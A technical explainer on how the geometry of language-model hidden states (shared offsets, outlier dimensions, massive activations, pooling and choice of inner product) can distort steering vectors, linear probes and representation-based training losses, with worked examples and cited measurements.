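# How the geometry of hidden states can mislead steering vectors and representation-based training losses

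## Hidden states, directions and how they are compared

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, and revises it many times before predicting the next token. In several alignment methods, researchers look for a direction in the space of hidden states that represents a concept such as honesty or refusal, then use that direction to monitor the model, change its behaviour while it runs, or train it. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out this approach as a research programme.

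Steering vectors and representation-based training losses depend on the lengths, angles and averages of hidden states. These measurements can be misleading because hidden states for unrelated texts often point in nearly the same direction, and a few coordinates can be thousands of times larger than the rest. The results also depend on which token's hidden state is used. A direction labeled "politeness" may therefore track something incidental, such as the length of the polite examples, instead of politeness.

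### From tokens to one vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model starts with a stored vector for each token, and each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The final hidden state is the starting vector plus the sum of all the updates. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares it to a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to. Because layers only add to the sum, anything an early layer writes, whether information about the text or a useless constant, stays there until a later layer cancels it.

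Each layer consists of a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, and attention, which moves information between tokens. In models that generate text, attention at a given position reads only that position and earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so only the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text.

Politeness is a property of a whole sentence or message, but a message of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at every layer. A pooling rule reduces these to one vector, usually by taking the last token's state or the mean of all the states. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. It scored each rule by the probability that a simple classifier ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The mean of all tokens scored 0.770 and the last token 0.764. The first token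 scored 0.502, about chance, because every text begins with the same start marker.

To compare two vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert}$$

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, but it does depend on the position of the origin. For example, $u = (10, 1)$ and $v = (10, -1)$ have a cosine of about 0.98. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, removes the part they share and leaves $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of −1. Subtracting an average taken over a broad set of texts is called centring.

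### One direction, put to three uses

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for politeness. Agarwal's benchmark contains something close to it under the name "deference": 700 polite training texts and 700 neutral or impolite ones, all from Polite-Guard, a dataset that Intel published. The researcher runs the model on every text, pools the hidden states at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

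$$v = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i=1}^{N_+} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{j=1}^{N_-} h(x_j^-)$$

The $x^+$ are the polite texts, the $x^-$ are the others, and $v$ is the mean difference. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction. Other methods include logistic regression and the first principal component of paired differences (the direction along which those differences vary most). The mean difference is the simplest, and on average it detected concepts best of the four methods Agarwal tried.

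To read politeness from a new text, a probe computes the score $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the text's hidden state, $w$ is the direction and $b$ is a fitted constant that sets the threshold. A positive score counts as polite. If every hidden state contains the same constant vector, that vector shifts every score by the same amount, and fitting $b$ corrects for the shift. The cosine between $w$ and $h$ has no such term, so the shared vector affects it more.

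**Steering.** The researcher adds the vector to the hidden states while the model writes its answer:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, with $\alpha$ as the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should make the answer more courteous and a negative one ruder. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large $\alpha$ can produce nonsense and a small one may do nothing. The usable range depends on the length of $v$ relative to $h$, and a few very large coordinates can almost entirely determine either length.

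**Training.** A representation-based loss makes the change permanent. In the version that Zou and colleagues call LoRRA, a frozen copy of the model processes the same request under an instruction to be polite ($x^+$), under an instruction to be rude ($x^-$), and under a neutral template ($x$). The difference between the polite and rude hidden states, added to the neutral one, becomes the target. Training then adjusts small matrices attached to the attention weights until the trained model's own hidden state approaches that target:

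$$L = \big\lVert\, h_{\text{train}}(x) - \big[\,h_{\text{frozen}}(x) + \alpha\,\big(h_{\text{frozen}}(x^+) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x^-)\big)\big]\,\big\rVert_2$$

The loss ignores positions before the response, and its full version allows a second, fixed direction in the target. Circuit breakers, a defence against harmful outputs, also train on hidden states. A bad target in a loss is more serious than a bad probe, because training builds the error into the model's weights, whereas someone may notice a probe's wrong reading.

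All three uses assume that the model encodes politeness as a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much stronger support for the weak form of this hypothesis, that some concepts are encoded as directions, than for the strong form, that all concepts are.

### Anisotropy, outlier dimensions and massive activations

Anisotropy means that hidden states spread unevenly over the available directions. The usual measurement takes many random pairs of texts and averages their cosines. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, write it as

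$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \cos\big(h(x), h(y)\big)$$

over $n$ random pairs. If vectors pointed every which way, $A$ would be near 0. The first measurements on the models BERT and GPT-2 came out close to 1 in some layers.

The average cosine does not quite measure isotropy. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses the mathematical definition, under which a distribution is isotropic when it has the same variance in every direction. Variance does not depend on the mean, but the average cosine depends on it heavily. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and falls to about 0 after centring, whatever the shape of the cloud of points. *IsoScore* gives the example of a centred two-dimensional cloud with 75 times more variance along one axis than along the other, which is perfectly isotropic by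 average cosine. A high average cosine is therefore good evidence of a shared offset, but the variance can be very uneven even when the average cosine is low. GPT-2 certainly has an offset, since the coordinates of its mean vector ranged from −32 to 198 on a sample of Wikipedia text.

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is far larger or more variable than the others across most tokens. Hämmerl and colleagues use a cut-off of three standard deviations, or five in the stricter version. Their clearest case is XLM-R, an older multilingual model that encodes text rather than generating it. At its eighth layer, the average cosine between random sentence pairs was 0.92, and coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of that. Anisotropy is broader, since several coordinates can combine into one dominant direction even if none of them is an outlier.

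A massive activation is a single number, at one token and one coordinate. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values that a short input produces at one layer. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. All four were in the same two coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values barely change with the input, and the tokens that carry them become attention sinks, which receive most of the attention from other tokens regardless of their own content.

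Outlier dimensions and massive activations are easy to confuse because both involve a few very large coordinates. An outlier dimension is large at most tokens, while a massive activation appears at only one or two tokens and the same coordinate is ordinary elsewhere. Sun and colleagues checked for overlap using an earlier definition of outlier dimensions, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none was a coordinate with massive activations. The 6% threshold is much looser than "most tokens", so the counts would change with the cut-off. But 6% of a 4,096-token text is still about 246 tokens, far more than the one or two where a massive activation appears.

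The largest hidden-state values also vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. By those figures, the latter two would have no massive activations. In the models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance there, while the other models need hundreds of components to account for as much. A correction that fixes a direction in one model may therefore be unnecessary in another.

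### What would count as following meaning

Surface statistics are token frequency, position, text length, template and answer format. Polite requests differ from curt ones in several of these. They tend to be longer, they contain "please" and "could", and many end in a question mark. A mean difference between polite and curt texts therefore contains these differences as well as politeness. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a "truthful" vector built from mostly simple sentences only makes a model write simple sentences. Agarwal partly addresses this problem by requiring paired texts to differ by no more than 25 tokens. The rule applies to concepts whose negative texts are rewrites of the positive ones, and deference is not one of those concepts.

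Human judgement is the natural standard for similarity between texts. Hämmerl and colleagues correlate the cosines between sentence pairs with people's ratings, from 0 to 5, of how close the sentences are in meaning. If the cosines instead vary with sentence length or the number of common words, they reflect surface features of the text rather than its meaning.

A steering vector should produce the right behaviour on new texts. Ye and colleagues ask the steered model generic questions unrelated to the target behaviour, and count a success only if the answer shows that behaviour and remains readable. A politeness vector, for example, should make answers about tides or tax forms courteous, not just longer. This standard is stricter than accurate reading, which Zou and colleagues class as evidence of correlation only. They ask for manipulation to show that a direction has a causal role, removal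 to show that it is necessary, and restoration to show that it is sufficient. In Agarwal's benchmark, some of the pooling rules that ranked highest for detection had steering effects near zero.

The third standard is stability when the format changes. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, looked for a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. In 95% of their training examples, singular subjects came in short phrases ("The grandfather") and plural ones came with a relative clause attached. On test texts with the same pattern, the mean difference was right 93% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 50% when sentence type no longer predicted number, and to 6% when the researchers reversed the link. A detector that responded only to relative clauses would be expected to score about 95%, 50% and 5%. The mean difference gave the same three figures in GPT-2,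 Gemma-2B and Ministral-3B, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to one model. The hidden states still contained information about number, since a direction that the researchers trained across both sentence types reached 84% in GPT-2 under the reversed link.

Politeness complicates the standard a little because some of its surface features are part of the concept. A request without "please", for example, is often less polite. A politeness direction therefore shouldn't have to ignore wording, but it should keep working when incidental features vary and the politeness stays the same.

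### Offset, large coordinates and the choice of tokens

If a direction fails these tests, there are three suspects in the geometry, and they call for different repairs.

The shared offset raises the cosine similarity between the hidden states of unrelated texts. Centring the hidden states, which means subtracting their mean, removes it. The offset also cancels in a mean difference if both sets of texts have the same offset, so it is unlikely to explain by itself why a steering vector built from a mean difference works badly. It is a more likely explanation when the vector is built from the polite texts alone.

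Large coordinates that vary from text to text remain after centring, and they can dominate distances, principal components and any loss that sums squared differences. The usual fixes are to set them to zero or to rescale the space so that every direction has equal variance (whitening). Hämmerl and colleagues review two competing explanations for outlier dimensions, one based on token frequency and the other on the vectors that encode position. Either would tie these coordinates to surface statistics. The large coordinates also overlap with the offset. Coordinate 588 of XLM-R has a mean of −15, which makes it a large part of that model's offset, so an experiment that deletes it tests the effects of the offset and the large coordinate together.

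The choice of tokens used to compute a steering vector can matter even without any change to the hidden-state space. Ye and colleagues kept the intervention fixed and changed only the source of the vector. With prompts alone as source texts, the steering success rate was 0.476 for the last token and 0.333 for the mean of all tokens. With prompts and answers together, it was 0.248 for the last token and 0.426 for the mean. Some of this surely reflects what the model encodes at each position. But the mean includes the first token, so in many models it also includes the massive activations.

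A rough calculation with the LLaMA2-7B figures shows how averaging over tokens could turn text length into a signal. A value of 2,622 at the first token adds 131 to that coordinate of the mean in a 20-token text, but only 26 in a 100-token text. If the polite texts are the long ones, the mean difference gains an entry of about −105 from length alone, in a space where a typical value is 0.2. Using only the last token avoids this problem but can introduce another. In the same model, the first full stop also carries massive activations, so a one-sentence statement that ends in a full stop has them at its last token, while a polite question that ends in a question mark does not.

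## What the mathematics predicts

The LLaMA2-7B arithmetic covered one coordinate and one pooling rule. A slightly more general model predicts how a shared offset and a few large coordinates affect each of the methods in use. Write the hidden state of a text $x$ as

$$h(x) = m + z(x)$$

where $m$ is the offset that all texts have in common and $z(x)$ varies from text to text and averages to zero. Everything about the text's meaning is in $z$, but so is everything about its length, format and vocabulary.

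### The shared offset

Suppose that $m$ has length 3, that every $z$ has length 1 and that the two are orthogonal. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the varying parts of two texts, the cosine between their full hidden states is

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{m\cdot m + z \cdot z'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert} = \frac{9+\rho}{10}$$

Unrelated texts, with $\rho = 0$, have a cosine of 0.90. Texts with $\rho = 0.5$ reach only 0.95, and even texts with opposite varying parts have a cosine of 0.80. Centring recovers $\rho$ exactly.

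This compression preserves the order of the pairs if all the varying parts have the same length, but the order can change if the lengths differ. Two unrelated texts whose varying parts have length 0.5 have a cosine of $9/9.25 = 0.97$, which is higher than the related pair's 0.95. If bland texts had smaller varying parts, for example, they would all have high cosines with one another, even when unrelated.

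A mean difference has no such problem:

$$v = (m + \bar z_+) - (m + \bar z_-) = \bar z_+ - \bar z_-$$

The offset cancels exactly, however large it is, so centring the hidden states first would change nothing. The average over the polite texts alone is $m + \bar z_+$, which includes the whole offset. If $\bar z_+$ has length 0.5 and points exactly towards politeness, this average has a cosine of only 0.16 with politeness. Steering with it would mostly add more of the offset.

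Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the point more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Under any change of coordinates $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the mean difference $v$ becomes $Av$ because the shift $t$ cancels. Computing the mean difference does not require a definition of angle or length, but computing principal components does, because ranking directions by variance means comparing variances in different directions on a single scale.

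However, if only the polite texts are in a chat template, each set has its own offset $m$, and $v$ includes the full difference between the two offsets.

### Coordinates with large variance

Subtraction removes only what is constant. Suppose politeness shifts the hidden state by 2 along one coordinate, and another coordinate, which has nothing to do with politeness, has a standard deviation of 30. A researcher collects 100 polite and 100 impolite texts without matching them. The two averages will differ in the second coordinate by chance, with a standard error of

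$$30\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}} \approx 4.2$$

The true difference is $(2, 0)$. An estimate off by one standard error is $(2, 4.2)$, which has a cosine of about 0.43 with the concept. The cosine rises to 0.78 with 700 texts per class, the size of Agarwal's deference set, and reaches 0.90 with about 1,900 per class. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 30 adds as much squared error as 900 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1.

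Matched pairs greatly reduce the sampling error in $v$. If the researcher rewrites each polite text as an impolite one, the topic, names and format stay the same, and their effect on the large coordinate cancels within the pair. With a correlation of $r$ between the two members of a pair, the standard error over $n$ pairs is $30\sqrt{2(1-r)/n}$. For $r = 0.95$ and 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.95 and the cosine is 0.90. Without matching, the same precision would require 2,000 texts per class. Matching doesn't change the formula for $v$, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of texts.

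In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) also rescale each pair's difference to length 1 before adding the differences. This prevents a few extreme pairs from determining the result. It does little if the same coordinate dominates nearly every pair's difference, because rescaling shrinks the concept's component by the same factor as that coordinate.

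Pairing also doesn't remove systematic differences other than the target concept. Suppose the polite version is usually longer, and the extra length moves the large coordinate by 3, a tenth of its standard deviation. The mean difference then tends towards $(2, 3)$, which has a cosine of 0.55 with the politeness direction, and adding more pairs only makes the estimate of this wrong direction more precise. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, exclude this case by definition, because they require pairs of contexts that change the target concept and leave every independent concept unchanged. They acknowledge that such pairs are hard to find.

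The same model makes predictions for other common operations. The right-hand column assumes centred hidden states in which all the other coordinates are small.

| Operation | Offset of length 3 | Coordinate with standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between two hidden states | 0.90 for unrelated texts | Usually near 1 or −1, depending on that coordinate's signs |
| Average over one set of 100 texts | Keeps the whole offset | Error of about 3 |
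| Mean difference, 100 unmatched texts per class | Cancels | Error of about 4.2 |
| First principal component | Follows the offset unless the researcher centres first | Follows that coordinate |
| Squared distance between two hidden states, as in a loss | Cancels | Counts 900 times as much as a coordinate with standard deviation 1 |

The last row matters for training because missing the target by 3 in the large coordinate adds 9 to a squared loss, while leaving out the politeness shift entirely adds only 4.

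### The Fisher discriminant

Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, takes the unequal variances into account. Let $S$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among texts of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. Fisher's criterion selects the direction $w$ that separates the class averages most, relative to the spread within the classes:

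$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top v)^2}{w^\top S w}$$

Substituting $u = S^{1/2}w$ turns this into $(u^\top S^{-1/2}v)^2 / (u^\top u)$, which is largest when $u$ is parallel to $S^{-1/2}v$. The solution is therefore

$$w \propto S^{-1} v$$

If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each entry of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance. If the politeness coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the bad estimate $(2, 4.2)$ becomes $(2, 0.005)$, which is almost exactly right. For bell-shaped distributions, this correction raises the share of new texts that a probe along the estimate classifies correctly from 51% to 84%, the highest any probe could achieve here.

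The same bad estimate may be nearly harmless for steering. Adding $(2, 4.2)$ moves the politeness coordinate by the full 2 and the other coordinate by 4.2, which is only 14% of that other coordinate's ordinary standard deviation. The damage is greater if the researcher rescales all steering vectors to a fixed length, because the politeness coordinate then moves by only 43% of the intended amount.

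How far the mean difference can stray from the Fisher direction depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Scoring*, prove that the lowest possible cosine between the two is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}$$

This minimum cosine is 1 when all variances are equal, 0.8 when $\kappa = 4$, and 0.07 (an angle of 86 degrees) when $\kappa = 900$. Two coordinates are enough to derive the formula. If they have variances 1 and $\kappa$ and the mean difference is $(a, b)$, the Fisher direction is $(a, b/\kappa)$. The cosine between these two directions is lowest when $b = \sqrt{\kappa}\,a$, so that the classes differ by the same number of standard deviations in both coordinates. Substituting this value of $b$ gives the formula.

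Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* that the two directions coincide only if $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that $S$ scales without turning. They also prove a looser bound, $1/\kappa$, and conclude that the directions are strongly correlated when the variances are not extremely uneven. But the variances probably are extremely uneven in some language models. If one direction out of 1,000 carries half the within-class variance, $\kappa$ is at least 999, and even the sharper bound guarantees a cosine of only 0.06.

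The correction is also difficult to apply in practice, because two hundred texts cannot determine the covariance of 4,096 coordinates, and the estimated matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\gamma$ to every variance, which makes the inverse stable but weakens the correction. In a simulation by Tamang and colleagues with 64 dimensions and 40 training examples per class, the gain from correcting was zero at $\kappa = 1$, grew with $\kappa$, and then fell at very large $\kappa$. They attribute the fall to unreliable estimates in the low-variance directions.

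In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a related correction raised average accuracy over ten datasets by 2.1 points in one version of the model and 1.9 in another. The gains tended to be larger where one direction carried more of the variance. They are modest for such uneven data, so the worst-case angle is probably a poor guide to the typical case. The correction also shrinks some of the useful signal, because it uses an uncentred matrix that combines the offset, the within-class variance and the differences between classes.

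### Reading and steering need different vectors

The weights that best extract a signal from data differ from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, and it holds for any linear probe. In an example from a later brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, one measurement equals the target minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Their sum is the target, so the best predictor gives both a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the target.

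The example carries over to hidden states. Suppose the first coordinate holds politeness minus length and the second holds length:

$$h = (p - l,\; l)$$

A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ reads politeness perfectly, but a change in politeness alone moves the hidden state along $(1, 0)$. Steering by adding the probe's weights raises politeness by 2 and length by 1, whereas adding $(1, 0)$ raises politeness by 1 and leaves length unchanged.

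Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data recovers the pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* writes the conversion as $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_s^{-1}$, where $W$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data and $\Sigma_s$ is that of the target. Applied to the Fisher direction, it gives a multiple of the mean difference, since $S \cdot S^{-1}v = v$. The mean difference is therefore the pattern, and the Fisher direction is the filter that extracts it. This predicts that probing should work better with the covariance correction and steering should work better without it. Nguyen and Leng cite an experiment on truthfulness in which probe weights steered much worse than activation differences.

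Haufe's conversion does not remove length or any other surface difference between the two sets of texts.

Yao and colleagues reach the same distinction by considering changes of coordinates. When a hidden state $h$ becomes $Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep the same output. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to compute the cosine between them, but that cosine is meaningful only once the researcher has chosen an inner product.

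### The dispute over the inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines all lengths and angles. The Euclidean inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Any symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues also defines an inner product, $u^\top M w$. Two directions can be orthogonal under one inner product and nearly parallel under another.

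*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that the cosine similarity between learned vectors can depend on a scaling that training leaves arbitrary. The paper studies linear recommender systems, which assign a vector to every user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of every item vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by 10 changes neither the predictions nor the loss. But it can change the cosine between items. Two items at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0, while after the rescaling they are at $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.98. In a full-rank model, one rescaling that leaves the predictions and loss unchanged gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

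A second objective penalises the size of user and item vectors separately, which removes this freedom and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues say it remains open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. Their proofs cover only linear models, and they expect, but do not prove, that deep networks have similar or worse problems.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the argument to neural networks. Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix $D$ doesn't change the output if the next layer's weights absorb $D^{-1}$. When Cain did this to a small network that classifies handwritten digits and another that classifies photographs, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines changed by an average of 0.13 in the first and 0.05 in the second. On this view, the metric is a free choice, and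 whitening is one option among many.

Park and colleagues agree that training does not determine the inner product, but they think that the structure of concepts can narrow it down. A language model's next-token probabilities depend only on dot products between the final hidden state $\lambda(x)$ and a stored output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

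Replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore add a principle: concepts that can vary independently should be orthogonal. Whether a word is English or French, for example, is independent of whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product with this property causal. If such concepts are also statistically independent across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, one inner product that fits is

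$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle_C = \gamma^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

The causal inner product also converts a probe into a steering vector, by multiplying the probe by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. Haufe's conversion multiplies by the covariance of the hidden states instead. The two give the same direction for every concept only if that covariance is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$, which neither derivation guarantees.

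The causal inner product has several weaknesses. The derivation leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principled reason. Their method also needs pairs of single tokens that express the concept. Nguyen and Leng object that truthfulness has no such pair, and that "king" and "queen" could represent adjacent playing cards just as well as gender.

The evidence for it is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) finds the orthogonality reported in this line of work almost everywhere, including where it should be absent. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a near-zero cosine between two concepts is weak evidence of anything. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes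 yet another inner product, derived from the model's internal representations.

The best reply to the free-choice view comes from the architecture. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, argue that RMSNorm and the additive residual stream privilege the zero vector and Euclidean length. RMSNorm is a step in many current models that rescales the hidden state before a layer reads it:

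$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i = g_i\, \frac{h_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g_i$ is a learned factor. The divisor is the Euclidean length, up to a constant. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold multiplies the length of $(1, 1)$ by 7.1 but the length of $(0.1, 1)$ by only 1.4, and no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo a change that differs from text to text. Rotating all hidden states, or rescaling them all by the same factor, avoids this problem and preserves cosines. Moving the origin does not avoid it, because the divisor changes by a different factor for different texts.

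This counters the claim of unlimited freedom for the residual stream, but not for the whole model. Attention compares tokens using two other sets of vectors, queries and keys. Yao and colleagues show that in ordinary attention, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the output unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore differ between sets of weights that compute the same function.

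RMSNorm also does not make cosine similarity a measure of meaning, because the weights that follow it can amplify a small coordinate and nearly ignore a large one. Mackey and colleagues tried other centres and norms, and they write that more work remains.

RMSNorm also makes centring riskier inside a running model than in a measurement. With an offset of length 3 and a varying part of length 1, the varying part makes up 0.32 of the normalised length. If someone subtracted the offset while the model ran, RMSNorm would scale up the varying part to fill the whole normalised length, and the next layer would receive it at 3.2 times its usual size. Centring a saved copy of the hidden states doesn't change what the next layer receives.

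### What the proofs leave open

A trained model has one particular set of weights, so the lengths and angles of its hidden states are facts about that model even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this objection to their argument. Someone steering a single model can use its geometry, but a claim about language models in general requires the same geometry to appear across training runs. Yao and colleagues say researchers rarely check whether it does.

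The derivations also assume convenient distributions. For example, the Fisher direction is the best probe when both classes are bell-shaped with the same covariance. Pham and colleagues consider a concept that changes how much a feature varies but not its average. The mean difference then has no component along that feature, however many texts the researcher collects.

The angle between a probe and a concept is a poor guide to the probe's error rate, as Tamang and colleagues warn about their own theorem. In the politeness example, a probe with a cosine of 0.43 with the concept was right 51% of the time. If the second coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 30, a probe at the same angle would be right 84% of the time.

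The effects of steering are even harder to predict. Park and colleagues prove that adding the right vector raises the probability of the target concept without affecting independent concepts, but their theorem applies to the final hidden state, just before the model picks a token. Researchers usually add the vector at an earlier layer, and the layers after it are nonlinear. For example, if the steering vector is orthogonal to the hidden state and has the same length, RMSNorm shrinks the original hidden state's contribution to 71% of what it would be without steering.

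The formulas also don't predict their most important inputs, which researchers have to measure in each model. These include the length of the offset, the variance of the large coordinates, and how strongly those coordinates respond to text length or word frequency.

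## Measurements of similarity in embedding spaces

Researchers can estimate the length of the offset and the variance of the large coordinates from any sample of hidden states, but establishing whether these properties do harm is harder. The vector of a word or sentence is usually called an embedding, and the model that produces it an encoder. Most studies of the question compare the cosines between pairs of embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the words or sentences are. The usual score is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the cosines put the pairs in the same order as the ratings do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

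### Cosine by layer and by coordinate

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured cosines at every layer of three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, random words from different sentences had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in layer 12. Upper layers were generally more anisotropic in ELMo and BERT too. Every layer was anisotropic except ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its characters and ignores the context.

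The meaning of a cosine depends on these averages. Suppose the same word in two sentences has a cosine of 0.95. The context hardly affects the word's vector if random pairs average 0, but if they average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than a typical random pair. Ethayarajh subtracted the random-pair average from each similarity to correct for this. Afterward, words from the same sentence were no more similar in GPT-2 than words chosen at random.

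Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a handful of coordinates caused much of this pattern. The cosine is a sum over coordinates, so each coordinate $i$ makes its own contribution:

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. In the last layer of XLNet, another early language model, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean of −0.084 and a standard deviation of 0.77.

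A coordinate with the same large value at every token raises all cosines without changing which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test, deleting the top coordinates and recomputing every cosine. The last two columns below give $r^2$, the share of the variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | $r^2$, one deleted | $r^2$, three deleted |
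|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In BERT and XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 largely determined which tokens counted as similar. GPT-2's top coordinate seems to have been mostly an offset, since deleting it changed little, and the variation came mainly from the next two coordinates. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, has no such dominant coordinates.

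The highest-variance of those coordinates also responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Raw cosine in these layers therefore partly measures position. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates, the average cosine between random pairs was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four transformers, and two uses of the same word were again more similar than two random words.

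### When another measure beats cosine

If a few coordinates distort the cosine, a measure that limits their influence should agree better with human judgement. Parupudi (2026) tested this in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, using 19 encoders, 19 measures that need no fitting, and seven datasets. The encoders ranged from sentence models with 22 million parameters to language models with seven billion. Three datasets had graded similarity ratings, two had paraphrase labels, and two had labels for whether one sentence implies another.

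Parupudi classed an encoder as anisotropic if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. The best alternative to cosine similarity beat it by an average of 0.055 in Spearman correlation on the nine anisotropic encoders, compared with 0.001 on the other ten. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results inflates the gain, but only slightly here, because a single rank-based measure gained 0.053.

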